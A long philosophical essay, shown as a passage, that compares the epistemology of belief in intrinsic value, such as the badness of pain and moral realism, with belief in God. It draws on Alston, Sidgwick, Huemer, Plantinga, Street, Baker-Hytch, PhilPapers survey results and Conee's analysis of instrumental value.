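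The idea that unpleasant feelings are the ones we *dislike* is harder to refute. Rachels imagines blindfolding someone and telling them to expect a hot poker on the small of their back, then touching them with ice. They cry out, and seem to dislike the feeling far more than its unpleasantness would justify. But one could equally say that the ice was very unpleasant for a moment because they were terrified.

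Rachels's more direct argument is that when you twist your ankle, the unpleasantness seems to be part of the feeling. He also doubts that the sensations stay the same when we lie down or take drugs. His father took Demerol, a strong painkiller, and thought it had turned a sharp pain into a duller one that didn't hurt. Rachels adds that people on such drugs are not in a good position to judge whether their pain feels as it did before.

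If Rachels is right, a creature could like agony and seek it out. A creature might generally pursue unpleasant feelings, avoid them or do neither, and it might like them, dislike them or do neither. The same options exist for pleasant feelings, so he counts 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible psychologies. Humans like and pursue pleasant feelings and dislike and avoid unpleasant ones, which looks like a remarkable coincidence given the other 80 possibilities. He does not think natural selection explains it, because if eating had been agony, evolution would have favoured creatures that sought agony.

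Rachels suggests that creatures with the other 80 psychologies may exist elsewhere in the universe, and that we are just lucky. We have no evidence of such creatures. On the rival view, unpleasant feelings are simply the ones we dislike, so only nine psychologies are possible and there is less to explain. That is some reason to prefer the rival view. But as Rachels notes, the objection resembles the argument that intelligent life would be too unlikely without God, and an atheist who rejects that argument may not be persuaded by this one.

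### Whether pleasures feel alike

Korsgaard also asks what nausea, migraine, menstrual cramps and pinpricks have in common that makes us call them all pains. If they share no single feeling, Hewitt has defined badness as a quality that does not exist. Opiates relieve physical pain and also calm many animals distressed by separation, which may count in Hewitt's favour. But the two kinds of distress could depend on some of the same brain chemistry and still feel quite different.

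Sinhababu compares pleasantness to brightness. Looking at a lemon is a very different experience from looking at the sky on a sunny day, but both are bright. He adds that if he is wrong, and there are several basic kinds of pleasant feeling, each will have its own kind of goodness. That would save his argument, but we would then need a way to compare the goodness of a massage with the goodness of seeing a friend succeed.

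Rachels agrees with Korsgaard that unpleasant experiences have no distinctive feeling in common. He suggests that they may be united by all being bad because of how they feel. If so, the existence of unpleasant experiences directly implies that some experiences are bad. He recognises that a sceptic may reject the word "unpleasant" as loaded and deny that any experience is unpleasant in this sense. His suggestion also makes observing badness less like observing a colour. If grief and cramps feel nothing alike, we cannot tell that both are bad by noticing the same quality in each, so we must be making some further judgment about them.

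### From one person's pain to everyone's reasons

Even people who deny that anything has intrinsic value can agree that pain is bad *for* the person who has it. But intrinsic value has to matter from every point of view, and Hewitt believes that the badness of pain does. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anybody who could help ought to, other things being equal. She also argues that the feeling makes no reference to any particular person, so it gives a reason to other people as well as to the person who has it. But the taste of salt makes no reference to any particular person either, and it does not give everyone a reason to do anything.

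Sinhababu argues that if another person has exactly the same experience as he does, the two experiences must have the same intrinsic properties, so if his pleasure is good, theirs is too. This works if his pleasure is simply good. If it is only good for him, it follows only that the other person's pleasure is good for the other person, which Fyfe could accept. Mill faced the same difficulty when he tried to add up the happiness of A, B and C.

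Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, thinks introspection supports only the modest claim that pleasure is unobjectionable and often something we come to desire. Hedonists need to show that more pleasure is always better, that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, and that nothing without pleasure is desirable in itself. These claims are about how to treat pleasure in every part of life, and Gloor doesn't see how anyone could learn them from how pleasure feels. He says he wouldn't work hard even to get millions of years of happiness, though he will work hard for other people or for things that mean something to him. He doesn't think pleasure feels any different to hedonists.

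Gloor takes this to disprove the claim that hedonism is true for everyone. That does not follow, since a realist can say that Gloor is failing to care about something good. But it suggests that two people can attend to the same kind of feeling and still disagree about how much it is worth pursuing. If so, they cannot tell from the feeling which of them is right. The objection is weaker against the claim that severe pain is bad in some way, because hardly anyone is indifferent to it.

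### Perceiving God

Many religious people say that they have experienced God's existence rather than inferred it. William Alston discusses an example in Peterson and VanArragon's *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Religion* (2020). A Swiss man, whom Alston calls Bonnet, suddenly felt God's presence, "as if his goodness and his power were penetrating me altogether". He saw and heard nothing, but felt that God was telling him to do his will from day to day.

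Alston thinks it is reasonable to believe what we seem to perceive unless we have a good enough reason not to. If you seem to see an elephant in your front yard, you should believe it is there unless you have strong reasons to think there are no elephants nearby or that your eyesight is faulty. Richard Swinburne calls this the principle of credulity. Michael Huemer defends a similar principle about how things seem, and his also covers moral intuitions.

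Alston's main argument for the principle is that without it we could not trust our senses either. We can't show that our senses are reliable just by pointing to the successful predictions they help us make, for example that milk will keep longer in the fridge, because we need our senses to find out whether the milk has kept. We have to give them some trust before we can show that they deserve any, and Alston thinks that experiences of God should get the same initial trust.

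Swinburne's case for God relies heavily on religious experience. He admits that the publicly available evidence alone is not strong enough to convince an unbeliever (Imperfect Cognitions, *the epistemology of religious testimony*, 2015). Martin (2008), in *The Principle of Credulity and Religious Experience*, calls the argument from religious experience crucial to Swinburne's theology.

A person who believes that pain is bad because it seems bad relies on much the same principle. If she is an atheist, she needs to explain why the principle supports her belief but not Bonnet's.

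### How the experiences compare

Almost everyone has felt pain, while many people have never felt that God was present. Alston replies that an experience can be informative even if it is rare, and that nobody thinks less of Einstein's insights because few people have had them. But other physicists could test Einstein's theory without having had his insight. Almost everyone can rely on their own experience of pain, but someone who has never seemed to perceive God has to rely on the reports of people who have. Swinburne therefore needs a second principle, about when to believe those reports.

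This favours belief in intrinsic value, but by less than it first appears, because almost everyone has felt pain but not everyone thinks its badness is independent of our attitudes. Korsgaard and Street, for example, have presumably had headaches, and they do not think this. Mystics also disagree with one another. Alston mentions people who think they perceive God telling them to commit murder, while others perceive God as supremely loving.

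Both kinds of experience are also hard to check. Evan Fales, who argues against Alston in Peterson and VanArragon, says that a religious experience justifies a belief only if we can cross-check it and show that it really came from God. Usually we can't. We can check experiences that lead to prophecies, but Fales thinks these prophecies almost always fail. A doctor can check that a patient is in pain by looking for an injury, watching the patient's face and seeing whether morphine helps, but none of this tests whether the pain is bad. Believers in value have no failed prophecies only because they have made none, so neither disputed claim has been checked more successfully than the other.

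A bigger difference is that God is supposed to exist outside Bonnet's mind, so Bonnet could have had the same feelings even if there were no God. Perhaps we can explain them entirely by what was happening in his brain. Alston answers that we can also explain seeing a tree by what happens in the brain, and that we still see the tree because it is one of the causes of that brain activity. God might similarly be a more distant cause of Bonnet's experience. But the retina is also one of the causes of seeing a tree, and we don't see the retina, so Alston has to show that God would be the right kind of cause.

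Hewitt avoids this difficulty by defining badness as part of what a person feels when she is in pain. On that definition, she can't have the feeling without the badness. This is the clearest advantage belief in value has over belief in God, but only for those who accept a definition like Hewitt's. Robust realists face the same problem as Bonnet, since the feeling could be exactly the same without the badness they believe in.

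If Bonnet said he felt as though someone loving and powerful was with him, an atheist could accept that description in full and still deny that God was there. Hewitt thinks that nobody can describe pain accurately without calling it bad. But Carlsmith's nihilist can likewise agree that pain "feels bad" without agreeing that it is bad.

The nihilist's position still sounds stranger than the atheist's. People often say they felt someone in the room when nobody was there, but hardly anyone would say, "I was in agony, and there was nothing bad about it, even for me." Fyfe can explain why, because he thinks a pain is bad for a person if she wants it to stop. He can also say that her agony gives a stranger no reason to help unless the stranger has a desire that helping would serve. Many people are sure this is false, but they can't have learned that it's false just from how their own pain feels.

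## Intuition as evidence, and doubts about where it comes from

People who are sure that a stranger's agony gives them a reason to help often say that they can tell this just by thinking about it. Philosophers call this an intuition. A person has an intuition when something seems true to her as she considers it, although she hasn't inferred it from anything else or perceived it with her senses. Most of us have the intuition that if Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Many robust realists think we learn the most basic truths about value in the same way.

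### Moore's two worlds

Moore used the isolation test to get clear intuitions about intrinsic value. In this test, we ask whether a thing would still be good if it existed alone. Money fails, since nobody could spend it. The test is meant to keep us from mistaking the value of a thing's effects for the value of the thing itself.

In *Principia Ethica* Moore used this sort of reasoning against Henry Sidgwick, who had taught him at Cambridge. Sidgwick thought it unreasonable to aim at producing beautiful things unless someone might enjoy them. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. Even if nobody ever saw either world, he thought, it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. If so, its beauty has some value that doesn't come from anyone's enjoyment.

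Westacott's objection still applies to the person imagining the beautiful world, even though nobody lives in it. She may be judging only by her own liking for mountains. Moore also changed his answer. Later in the same book he said that unseen beauty has so little value that we can neglect it, and in *Ethics* (1912) he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it included some feeling. His later view may be right, but he reached it by the same kind of reflection as the first.

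### What Sidgwick required of a self-evident principle

Sidgwick was stricter about which intuitions to trust. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he set four conditions for accepting a principle as self-evident:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, so that we are not mistaking a strong feeling or a familiar custom for an insight.
3. It is consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
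4. Other people who are equally able to judge do not deny it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Sidgwick thought that if someone denies what seems obvious to me, and I have no more reason to suspect that she is mistaken than that I am, I should be neutral for the time being.

Sidgwick found that most everyday moral rules fail his conditions. "We ought to keep our promises" seems obvious until we ask about a promise obtained by fraud, and then people hesitate or disagree. He thought a few abstract principles did better, including the principle that each person's good matters as much, from the point of view of the universe, as anyone else's. This would explain why a stranger's agony gives us a reason to help. But he found it just as evident that each of us can reasonably put our own happiness first. He admitted that he could not reconcile the two principles, so he could not accept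 both under his third condition, which requires consistency.

Belief in God fails the fourth condition, since many thoughtful people deny that God exists. The belief that happiness is good regardless of what anyone wants fails it too, because Harman's nihilist and Fyfe are not obviously worse judges than Moore. "Agony is worse than enjoyment" might pass, only because a sceptic can read it as a claim about what is worse *for* someone.

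Professional philosophers do not always meet the second condition, as Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found in a large survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. One question asked whether to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Another asked whether to save five people by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Among the philosophers who would not push the man, about 84% would divert the trolley if they saw that question first, but only 67% if they had already seen the footbridge question. The order of the questions cannot affect what anyone ought to do. But of the 9,900 such comparisons Bourget and Chalmers made, only one other stood out as clearly.

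### Huemer's principle

Michael Huemer requires much less of an intuition than Sidgwick did. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has a defeater, which is a reason that takes the justification away. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter says he painted it white, you have a reason to think it isn't red. If you notice a red lamp shining on the wall, you have a reason not to rely on how it looks, though it may still be red.

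Two of Huemer's examples of moral intuitions are that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime she did not commit. On his principle, we can reasonably believe these claims without first proving them.

He argues that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. People who reject it have presumably thought about the arguments, and the principle now seems false to them. If the way things seem never justifies a belief, their rejection is unjustified. This is a good answer to anyone who gives no weight to how things seem. But a critic can hold that how things seem matters only when we have some reason to trust the kind of appearance in question.

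The philosopher Peter Markie gives an example that supports such a critic. Two prospectors see the same yellow pebble, and it looks like gold to one because he has learned to recognise gold and to the other because he badly wants to find some. Huemer's principle seems to give both men the same initial justification, although the second man's belief is wishful thinking. Huemer can reply that the second man loses his justification once he realises how his wishes are affecting him. That may be right, but most of us want our happiness to matter, and many people want there to be a God, so the example should worry both kinds of believer.

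A believer in intrinsic value also needs it to seem true that enjoyment would be better than suffering whatever anyone wanted. The intuition that enjoyment is better than suffering isn't enough, because Fyfe can agree with it, and someone could easily have it without the stronger intuition.

### Plantinga and the Great Pumpkin

Alvin Plantinga, an American Christian philosopher, makes a similar case for belief in God. Everyone has to believe some things without inferring them from other beliefs, or the chain of reasons would never end. A belief is properly basic if it is rational to hold it without such an inference. On a traditional view, only three kinds of belief qualify: self-evident truths, reports of one's own state of mind, and what is evident to the senses.

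In *Reason and Belief in God* (1983), Plantinga objects that this rule excludes too much. It would exclude my belief that I had breakfast this morning, which I remember rather than infer from other beliefs. The rule also seems to exclude itself, because it isn't self-evident, a report of someone's state of mind, or something we can see, and nobody has derived it from beliefs of these kinds.

Plantinga thinks belief in God can be basic in much the same way as a memory. A woman looking at the night sky may find herself believing that God made it, and a man who has cheated a friend may come to believe that God disapproves. The beliefs arise in those circumstances, as my belief that there is a tree arises when I look at one, without the sky or the guilt serving as a premise in an argument. Plantinga accepts that such beliefs can still have defeaters.

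He also raises the obvious objection that if belief in God can be properly basic, any belief can be. His example comes from the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which a boy called Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises from the pumpkin patch every Halloween.

Plantinga replies that someone who rejects one bad rule doesn't have to accept every belief, just as someone who rejects a bad theory of meaning can still recognise nonsense. He thinks we should look for a better rule by collecting clear examples of beliefs that are and aren't properly basic, and seeing what distinguishes them. Christians will count belief in God as properly basic and belief in the Great Pumpkin as not. Atheists may choose different examples, but Plantinga doesn't see why Christians should have to use them. Christians can also say that God gave people a natural tendency to believe in him, and that nothing similar makes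 people believe in the Great Pumpkin.

This answers the charge that anything goes, but it lets other communities reason in the same way. A community of people like Linus could include belief in the Great Pumpkin among their clear examples and say that he gave them the belief. Plantinga would say that they were mistaken, since there is no Great Pumpkin. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he argues that if God exists, belief in God probably comes from a faculty that God designed to produce it, and that if God does not exist, it probably doesn't come from any faculty aimed at the truth. A critic therefore can't show that the belief lacks the right sort of source without first showing that it is false, but this gives an undecided person no reason to believe it.

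A similar problem arises for intrinsic value. Suppose it seems obvious to someone that granite is good in itself. On Huemer's principle, she has some justification for believing it. Huemer can reply that hardly anyone has this intuition, and that she should lose confidence when she finds that nobody shares it. Both points are reasonable, but they make the justification depend on how many people agree, and by that standard belief in God also has support, because a great many people share it.

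### Whether a realist can refuse the believer

An atheist who relies on Huemer's principle to defend intrinsic value might say that it doesn't seem to her that God exists, so the principle gives her no justification for believing in God. But she couldn't then criticise Bonnet, who felt God's presence, merely for having no argument, because the principle supports people to whom God's existence does seem true.

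She could instead restrict the principle to truths we can discover by thinking. "Agony is bad" is a general claim, like a theorem, while "God exists" is about one particular being, and we don't usually find out what exists just by thinking. But Huemer's argument for the principle applies to every kind of appearance, including sight and memory, so she would need another argument for the restricted version. Many theists would also reply that God exists necessarily, as numbers are supposed to.

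Her best option is to accept that Bonnet has some justification and argue that he also has defeaters. The amount of suffering in the world is some evidence against a perfectly good and powerful God, but not against the claim that suffering is bad. She might also argue that religions contradict one another and that psychologists can explain religious belief without God, but people disagree about values too, and scientists also explain why we have the values we do. If she uses these as defeaters for Bonnet's belief, she has to show that they weaken her own belief less.

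### Explaining where the beliefs come from

Sharon Street presents the problem for value as a dilemma in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Almost everyone thinks that they have more reason to care for their own children than for strangers' children, and that we should return favours. Ancestors with these tendencies would have left more descendants. We could have had very different values. For example, a creature could think that something being purple is a reason to scream at it.

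Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, our values are probably mostly wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, where we would arrive only by luck.

If realists say that evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value, they presumably mean that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable. Street thinks this is a bad scientific hypothesis. Parents who thought they should feed their children had more surviving children because they fed them, and we can explain this without supposing that the thought was true. This is Harman's point about the burning cat, with evolution in place of the observer's upbringing. Street concludes that we should keep our values but give up realism, and think of values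 as depending on our attitudes.

Cognitive scientists of religion offer a similar account of belief in gods. Justin Barrett suggests that people have a mental system that is quick to detect other agents. Our ancestors could die if they failed to notice a leopard, but lost only a few minutes if they mistook the wind for one. We therefore tend to sense agents that aren't there. We also look for purposes. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young children often prefer to say that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves on them. These tendencies might lead people to believe in invisible agents who made the world, whether or not there were any. Barrett, himself a Christian, doesn't think his account refutes his religion.

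### The same argument against both beliefs

In *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, Baker-Hytch applies four versions of the debunking argument to moral belief and to belief in God. He considers only robust realism, because he thinks it is more clearly at risk than naturalism. Each argument is meant to show that our beliefs about values or God are not knowledge, even if values and God exist.

In the counterfactual version, we would have evolved the same beliefs even if the facts had been completely different. This is hard to evaluate, because realists think that the basic truths about value could not have been different, and many theists think that God could not have failed to exist. Baker-Hytch considers it anyway, since philosophers often reason usefully about things that may be impossible. Robust realists usually think that value has no effects. If so, our species would have had the same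 history, and we would have had the same beliefs, whatever was valuable. According to theists, however, without God there would have been no universe, and so nobody to believe in God falsely.

The philosopher Joshua Thurow gives an example that makes this reasoning look illegitimate. Jones believes, out of wishful thinking, that there is beer in his fridge, and there is. It rests on a button that would annihilate Jones if anyone removed the beer. So Jones could never falsely believe that he had beer, but he still doesn't know he has it. Thurow concludes that we should ignore the fact, if it is one, that we depend on God for our existence.

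Baker-Hytch partly agrees. He adds the case of Dorothy, who comes to believe in the Big Bang by reading a book that, unknown to her, is medieval science fiction. The Big Bang is the ultimate cause of the book, as it is of everything, but she still doesn't know that it happened. He thinks belief in God is different because it responds to order and personhood, which theists regard as traces of God. To test this, we would have to imagine a world without God and decide whether it would still contain order and persons. Baker-Hytch thinks it may be unfair to theists to say that it would. But atheists believe that our own world has order and persons without God, so they have no reason to accept that belief in God passes this test.

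Two more versions, which Baker-Hytch treats as equivalent, are that it would be a coincidence if our beliefs were true and that it is improbable that most of them are. If we flipped a coin to decide whether each nearby galaxy has an odd or even number of stars, we should not expect to be right very often, because nothing connects the coin with the stars.

David Enoch answers this by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution leads us to approve of things that help us survive, and if survival is good, those things tend to be good as well. Our beliefs about value will therefore tend to be true, even though the truth had no part in producing them. Knut Skarsaune gives a similar answer, but assumes that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

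Critics object that Enoch can't assume that survival is good when the argument has put all our beliefs about value in doubt. His defenders reply, much as Alston did about experiences of God, that banning this sort of assumption would stop us from trusting our senses too. But when we use our senses to check our senses, we can find a conflict, as when two witnesses disagree or a stick that looks bent feels straight. With Enoch's method, somebody who assumed that extinction was good could conclude that evolution had made us wrong about nearly everything, and the method would not show whether they or Enoch was mistaken.

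Theists may be able to avoid this circle by arguing for God from premises that don't mention God, such as the fact that the laws of physics allow life, and then saying that God would probably have given us a reliable tendency to believe in him. Baker-Hytch knows of nobody who has tried to argue from wholly non-moral premises that our moral beliefs are reliable. However, this advantage helps believers like Bonnet only if some of the arguments for God succeed.

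According to the last version, companions in guilt, whatever produces these beliefs has already produced many false ones. People who sense agents everywhere have believed in ghosts and thousands of gods. Baker-Hytch replies that belief in one God also depends on teachers, texts and traditions, so it may not come from the same process as belief in ghosts. This argument is harder to use against moral belief, because a critic who says our ancestors were wrong to despise foreigners has to rely on some moral belief of her own.

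A critic can also argue from disagreement, as Sinhababu did about morality. Baker-Hytch thinks this argument damages moral and religious belief about equally. Either kind of believer can reply that people agree about a common core. If three navigation devices in the same place show Bicester, Abingdon and Didcot as their location, we can't trust any of them about the town, but we may trust that we are somewhere near Oxfordshire. The common core of morality may look larger than that of religion, but it probably doesn't include the claim that values are independent of attitudes.

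Baker-Hytch also notices that debunking arguments threaten moral beliefs more broadly than belief in God. Any argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise, so if our basic moral intuitions are unreliable, reasoning from them won't help. Street compares this to trying to clean something with dirty tools. Most arguments for God don't assume that God exists, so to undermine them a debunker would have to attack our ability to reason about philosophy in general.

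Some realists reply that evolution can't explain all our moral intuitions. Sidgwick's principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is a plausible example, since people who lived by it would probably have left fewer descendants. Debunkers can then argue, without appealing to evolution, that if values have no effects, our brains have no way to detect them. This argument would also threaten mathematical knowledge, if numbers exist and have no effects. It doesn't apply to belief in God, because God is supposed to have effects.

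Baker-Hytch concludes that belief in God is slightly less exposed to debunking than belief in robust moral facts. This is a problem for an atheist who thinks that science has debunked religion but not belief in intrinsic value. Theists get most of their advantage from the claim that God makes things happen, but that claim also opens their belief to another challenge, because we might look for such a God and fail to find one.

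### Whether God would protect moral knowledge

The comparison changes if a person believes in both God and robust moral facts. God could have arranged evolution to give us mostly true moral beliefs, and Baker-Hytch accepts that moral belief would then share the advantages of belief in God. Several philosophers have made similar points in passing. Kieran Setiya thinks God may be the only hope for ethical knowledge if moral facts are independent of us. Some theists use this as an argument for God.

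Morton, in *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, thinks the theist's explanation of moral knowledge is less simple than it looks. The natural version is that God, being morally perfect, would want us to be good, and that we need moral knowledge to be good. But a belief about what a morally perfect being would want is itself a moral belief, and the debunking argument has put our moral beliefs in doubt. A theist who relies on it is doing what Enoch's critics accuse Enoch of doing.

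Morton repairs the explanation by starting from what God wants instead of what is right. Suppose God loves us and wants us to be happy. Whatever the moral truths are, God knows them and acts on them, so if we knew them we would be more like God. If being like God makes us happier, God has a reason to give us moral knowledge. To test whether a claim is morally neutral, Morton asks whether it would still be true if we had different moral reasons. "God knows the moral truth" would still be true, so the theist can use it without begging the question. Morton adds that a theist could start from God's desire for his own glory instead.

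This is ingenious, but it works only if God takes an interest in us, as Morton recognises. He also assumes that God has no stronger reason to leave us ignorant, and treats this as a background condition rather than part of the explanation. That seems too easy, because many theists explain suffering by saying that God may have good reasons for it that we can't understand. If so, God may also have good reasons for letting us be wrong about morality, and we could hardly rule them out by relying on the moral beliefs in doubt.

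A theist might rely on revelation instead, since someone who learns from God that cruelty is wrong doesn't need to trust her own intuition. But revelation would not explain how people who have never accepted one know that cruelty is wrong. Neither explanation helps an atheist, who has to answer Street with something like Enoch's assumption or give up robust realism.

### What philosophers believe

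Sidgwick thought that disagreement among competent judges should lower our confidence, so it is worth knowing how much of it there is. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Bourget and Chalmers report these results for the two relevant questions:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards | Other |
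|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Moral realism 62% | Moral anti-realism 26% | 12% |
| God | Theism 19% | Atheism 67% | 14% |

People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and area of specialisation, support for realism fell by about two percentage points, and support for theism hardly changed.

These figures imply that at least 29% of philosophers are both atheists and moral realists, since 62% and 67% add up to 129%. The true figure is probably higher. Carini, in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, says that 59% of the atheists in the survey were realists, but doesn't show how he calculated this. That would make atheist realists about two-fifths of all philosophers.

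But many of these realists do not believe in the kind of value that Fyfe and Harman's nihilist reject most firmly. Of the 1,024 philosophers who answered a more detailed question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 32% favoured naturalist realism and 27% favoured non-naturalism, which is close to robust realism. 21% favoured constructivism, the view that moral truths depend in some way on how we reason or choose, and only 5% were error theorists. So robust realism is not much more popular among philosophers than belief in God.

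Theists are somewhat more likely than atheists to be moral realists, but the connection is weak. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a correlation of 0.179 between atheism and moral anti-realism in the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009. Philosophers' answers about God therefore accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their answers about moral realism (0.179 squared). The pair is not among the strongest correlations listed for 2020, which go down to about 0.35.

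Robust realism may be more closely connected with religion. In 2020, non-naturalism about morality correlated at 0.40 with the view that a designer explains why the universe is suited to life, and that view correlated at 0.72 with theism. This doesn't show that robust realists get their view from religion, since people who already think science leaves something out may be more open to both.

If we treat the majority of philosophers as a guide, we should be moral realists and atheists. But among philosophers of religion, 78% of those who chose a side accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. These specialists may know the arguments better, or religious people may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion, and Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell which from their data. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites recent studies suggesting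 that factors of this kind do influence what philosophers of religion think. Specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, don't clearly favour one side. They were more likely than other philosophers to accept both non-naturalism (39% to 29%) and expressivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes (16% to 11%).

Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it independently. Philosophers read the same books and teach one another, and they seldom change their minds. Among those who took both surveys, support for moral realism rose from 55% to 56% over eleven years, and support for theism from 10% to 11%. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on it.

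### What other people believe

Realists often say that ordinary people share their view. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested this in a 2008 study. They asked people whether they agreed with various statements, then told them that someone else disagreed and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. Participants treated moral claims as more objective than claims about taste or social convention, though less objective than claims about scientific fact. Their answers also varied from one moral claim to another. They were much more likely to treat as objective the claim that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong than the claim that abortion is permissible.

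This suggests that people are realists about some moral questions and not others, but it may only show that they are surer about bank robbery than about abortion. Someone who says that neither person need be mistaken about abortion could mean that there is no truth about it, which is a form of anti-realism. She could also mean, without denying that there is a truth, that the question is difficult, that the two people were imagining different circumstances, or that it would be rude to call a stranger wrong.

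In a forum comment, *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, a researcher who studies this problem reports considerable evidence that members of the public interpret the same metaethics questions differently. The researcher is confident that philosophers also differed in how they understood the PhilPapers question, though probably less radically.

Psychologists have tried to design better surveys. In one, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, and many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own moral beliefs and on those dominant in their culture. If this result is right, Brink is wrong to say that we begin as realists. The result also limits what Huemer's principle can do, because the principle doesn't justify people in believing that value is independent of attitudes if it doesn't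 seem so to them.

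## The argument that means must end in something good in itself

Some philosophers have tried to prove that intrinsic value exists by reasoning alone, without relying on an intuition about any particular thing. They start from the fact that some things are useful, such as the alarm clock of the woman saving for a week by the sea. If the alarm is good only because it gets her to work, and work is good only because of the wages, it seems the chain must end in something that doesn't get its goodness from anything else. Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher who rejected this argument, described it as the idea that a useful thing borrows its value from whatever it leads to, but "something must possess value in itself, or nothing can get any value."

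Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, compares this argument with the first-cause argument for God. Aquinas gave an argument of that kind, using the example of a stick that moves only because a hand moves it. He thought that nothing would move if the series of movers had no first member. But he didn't think reason alone could rule out an endless line of ancestors, because a man can have children after his own father has died.

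A means depends on its end for its value much as a moving stick depends on the hand for its motion, whereas a son can have children without his father's help. If the week by the sea turned out to be worthless, and the wages were good for nothing else, the alarm would be worthless too. Aquinas, in *Treatise on Happiness*, similarly argues that without an ultimate end nobody would desire anything. But that is a claim about what people want, and an argument for intrinsic value has to be about what is good. Fyfe could accept Aquinas's claim, because the woman can want the week by the sea for itself whether or not it has any value apart from her wanting it.

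### Objections to the argument

Beardsley considered a version of the argument which claims that we couldn't know that anything is useful unless we knew that something was good in itself. He answered that we know from experience that health is useful. Healthy people can get on with what they are doing, while ill people run into more problems and are less able to solve them. We can find this out without deciding what is good in itself.

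Conee replies that this shows only that health helps people get what they seek, which may not be good. Steady hands, for example, help a pickpocket steal. To know that health leads to something good, we would also have to know that people's freedom to pursue their aims is good or leads to something else that is good.

Beardsley went further and argued that nobody could know that a thing has intrinsic value, and that the idea is therefore of no use to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that something could have intrinsic value even if we could never know it. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a justified belief in intrinsic value.

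Paul Taylor, another American philosopher, thought that the chain of means might never end. He described a world of "practical people" who are good at getting things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another. They judge each thing to be good only as a means to something else or as a part of it, and so on forever. Conee replies that these people may be wrong. Taylor describes people who judge an endless series of things to be useful, but he still has to show that those things really are useful.

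In 1967, Harman said that he saw no inconsistency in an endless series of things, each desirable only because of the next. He reconstructed the argument mathematically to see where it might go wrong. Suppose we can give everything a number for the value it contributes by itself. To find the total value of an action, we multiply each thing's number by its probability given the action, then add up the results. If all the numbers are zero, every total is zero, so an action can have a positive total only if something has a positive number. Harman doubted that we can assign numbers in this way.

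Conee points out that even if we can, this doesn't prove that anything good in itself ever happens. Suppose the joy of recovering from an illness would be worth 10, and a medicine makes it 70% likely. On Harman's formula, the medicine contributes 7, even if the patient never recovers. Conee doesn't think we should call such a medicine useful. If someone gives you ten dollars and it does you nothing but harm, the gift has no instrumental value, however likely it was to help.

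### What "useful" can mean

Conee thinks these philosophers disagreed because they meant different things by "instrumental value". He considers several meanings and asks, for each, whether a thing could be useful in that sense if nothing good in itself ever happened.

| A thing is useful if it... | Must something good in itself happen? |
|---|---|
| leads to something good in itself | Yes, by definition |
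| often helps people get what they seek | No |
| makes something good more likely | No |
| leads to something good on balance, or prevents something bad on balance | No |
| leads to something good on balance, ignoring any value that comes from preventing evils | Yes, but this needs a proof |

We can't prove that intrinsic value exists just by defining "useful" as "leading to something good in itself". A theist could equally define "creature" as "something God made" and then point to a squirrel as proof that God exists. Conee adds that the definition doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "useful". A party might be enjoyable in itself but cause just enough misery afterwards to cancel out the enjoyment. We wouldn't call sending the invitations useful if it led only to the party and that misery.

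His main example of usefulness without intrinsic goodness is an inoculation that prevents a dreadful disease. It is valuable even if nothing good ever follows. The Dutch boy in the story who plugged a hole in the dike also did something valuable, because he prevented a flood.

These examples don't help someone who denies intrinsic value altogether. The inoculation is valuable because the disease would have been bad, and we can ask why. If the answer is that it would have caused pain, we can ask what is bad about pain. This chain seems to need an end as much as the other one, but it ends in something bad in itself. Fyfe would have to say that the disease would have been bad only because people want to avoid it or its effects.

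The bad thing doesn't have to happen, either. An aspirin can be good because it prevents a headache, even though the headache never happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes it as more plausible that the *concept* of being good or bad because of something else depends on the concept of being good or bad in itself. But this dependence doesn't show that either concept applies to anything.

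### Conee's proof

Conee recognises that some people will want a truly useful thing to contribute to something positively worthwhile, not just to prevent an evil. He calls an event positively worthwhile if it is good on balance even after we subtract any value that it and its effects get from preventing things. A thing is useful in the strict sense if it helps to cause a positively worthwhile event.

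The woman's alarm, work, wages and week by the sea make a chain of four links. Suppose that each leads only to the next, and that the week by the sea is worth 10 in itself while the other links have no value of their own. Each link's total value is its own value plus the total value of the next link:

- Week by the sea: 10
- Wages: 0 + 10 = 10
- Work: 0 + 10 = 10
- Alarm: 0 + 10 = 10

The chain is worth the sum of the links' *own* values, which is 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. Adding these totals instead would give 40, because it would count the same holiday four times.

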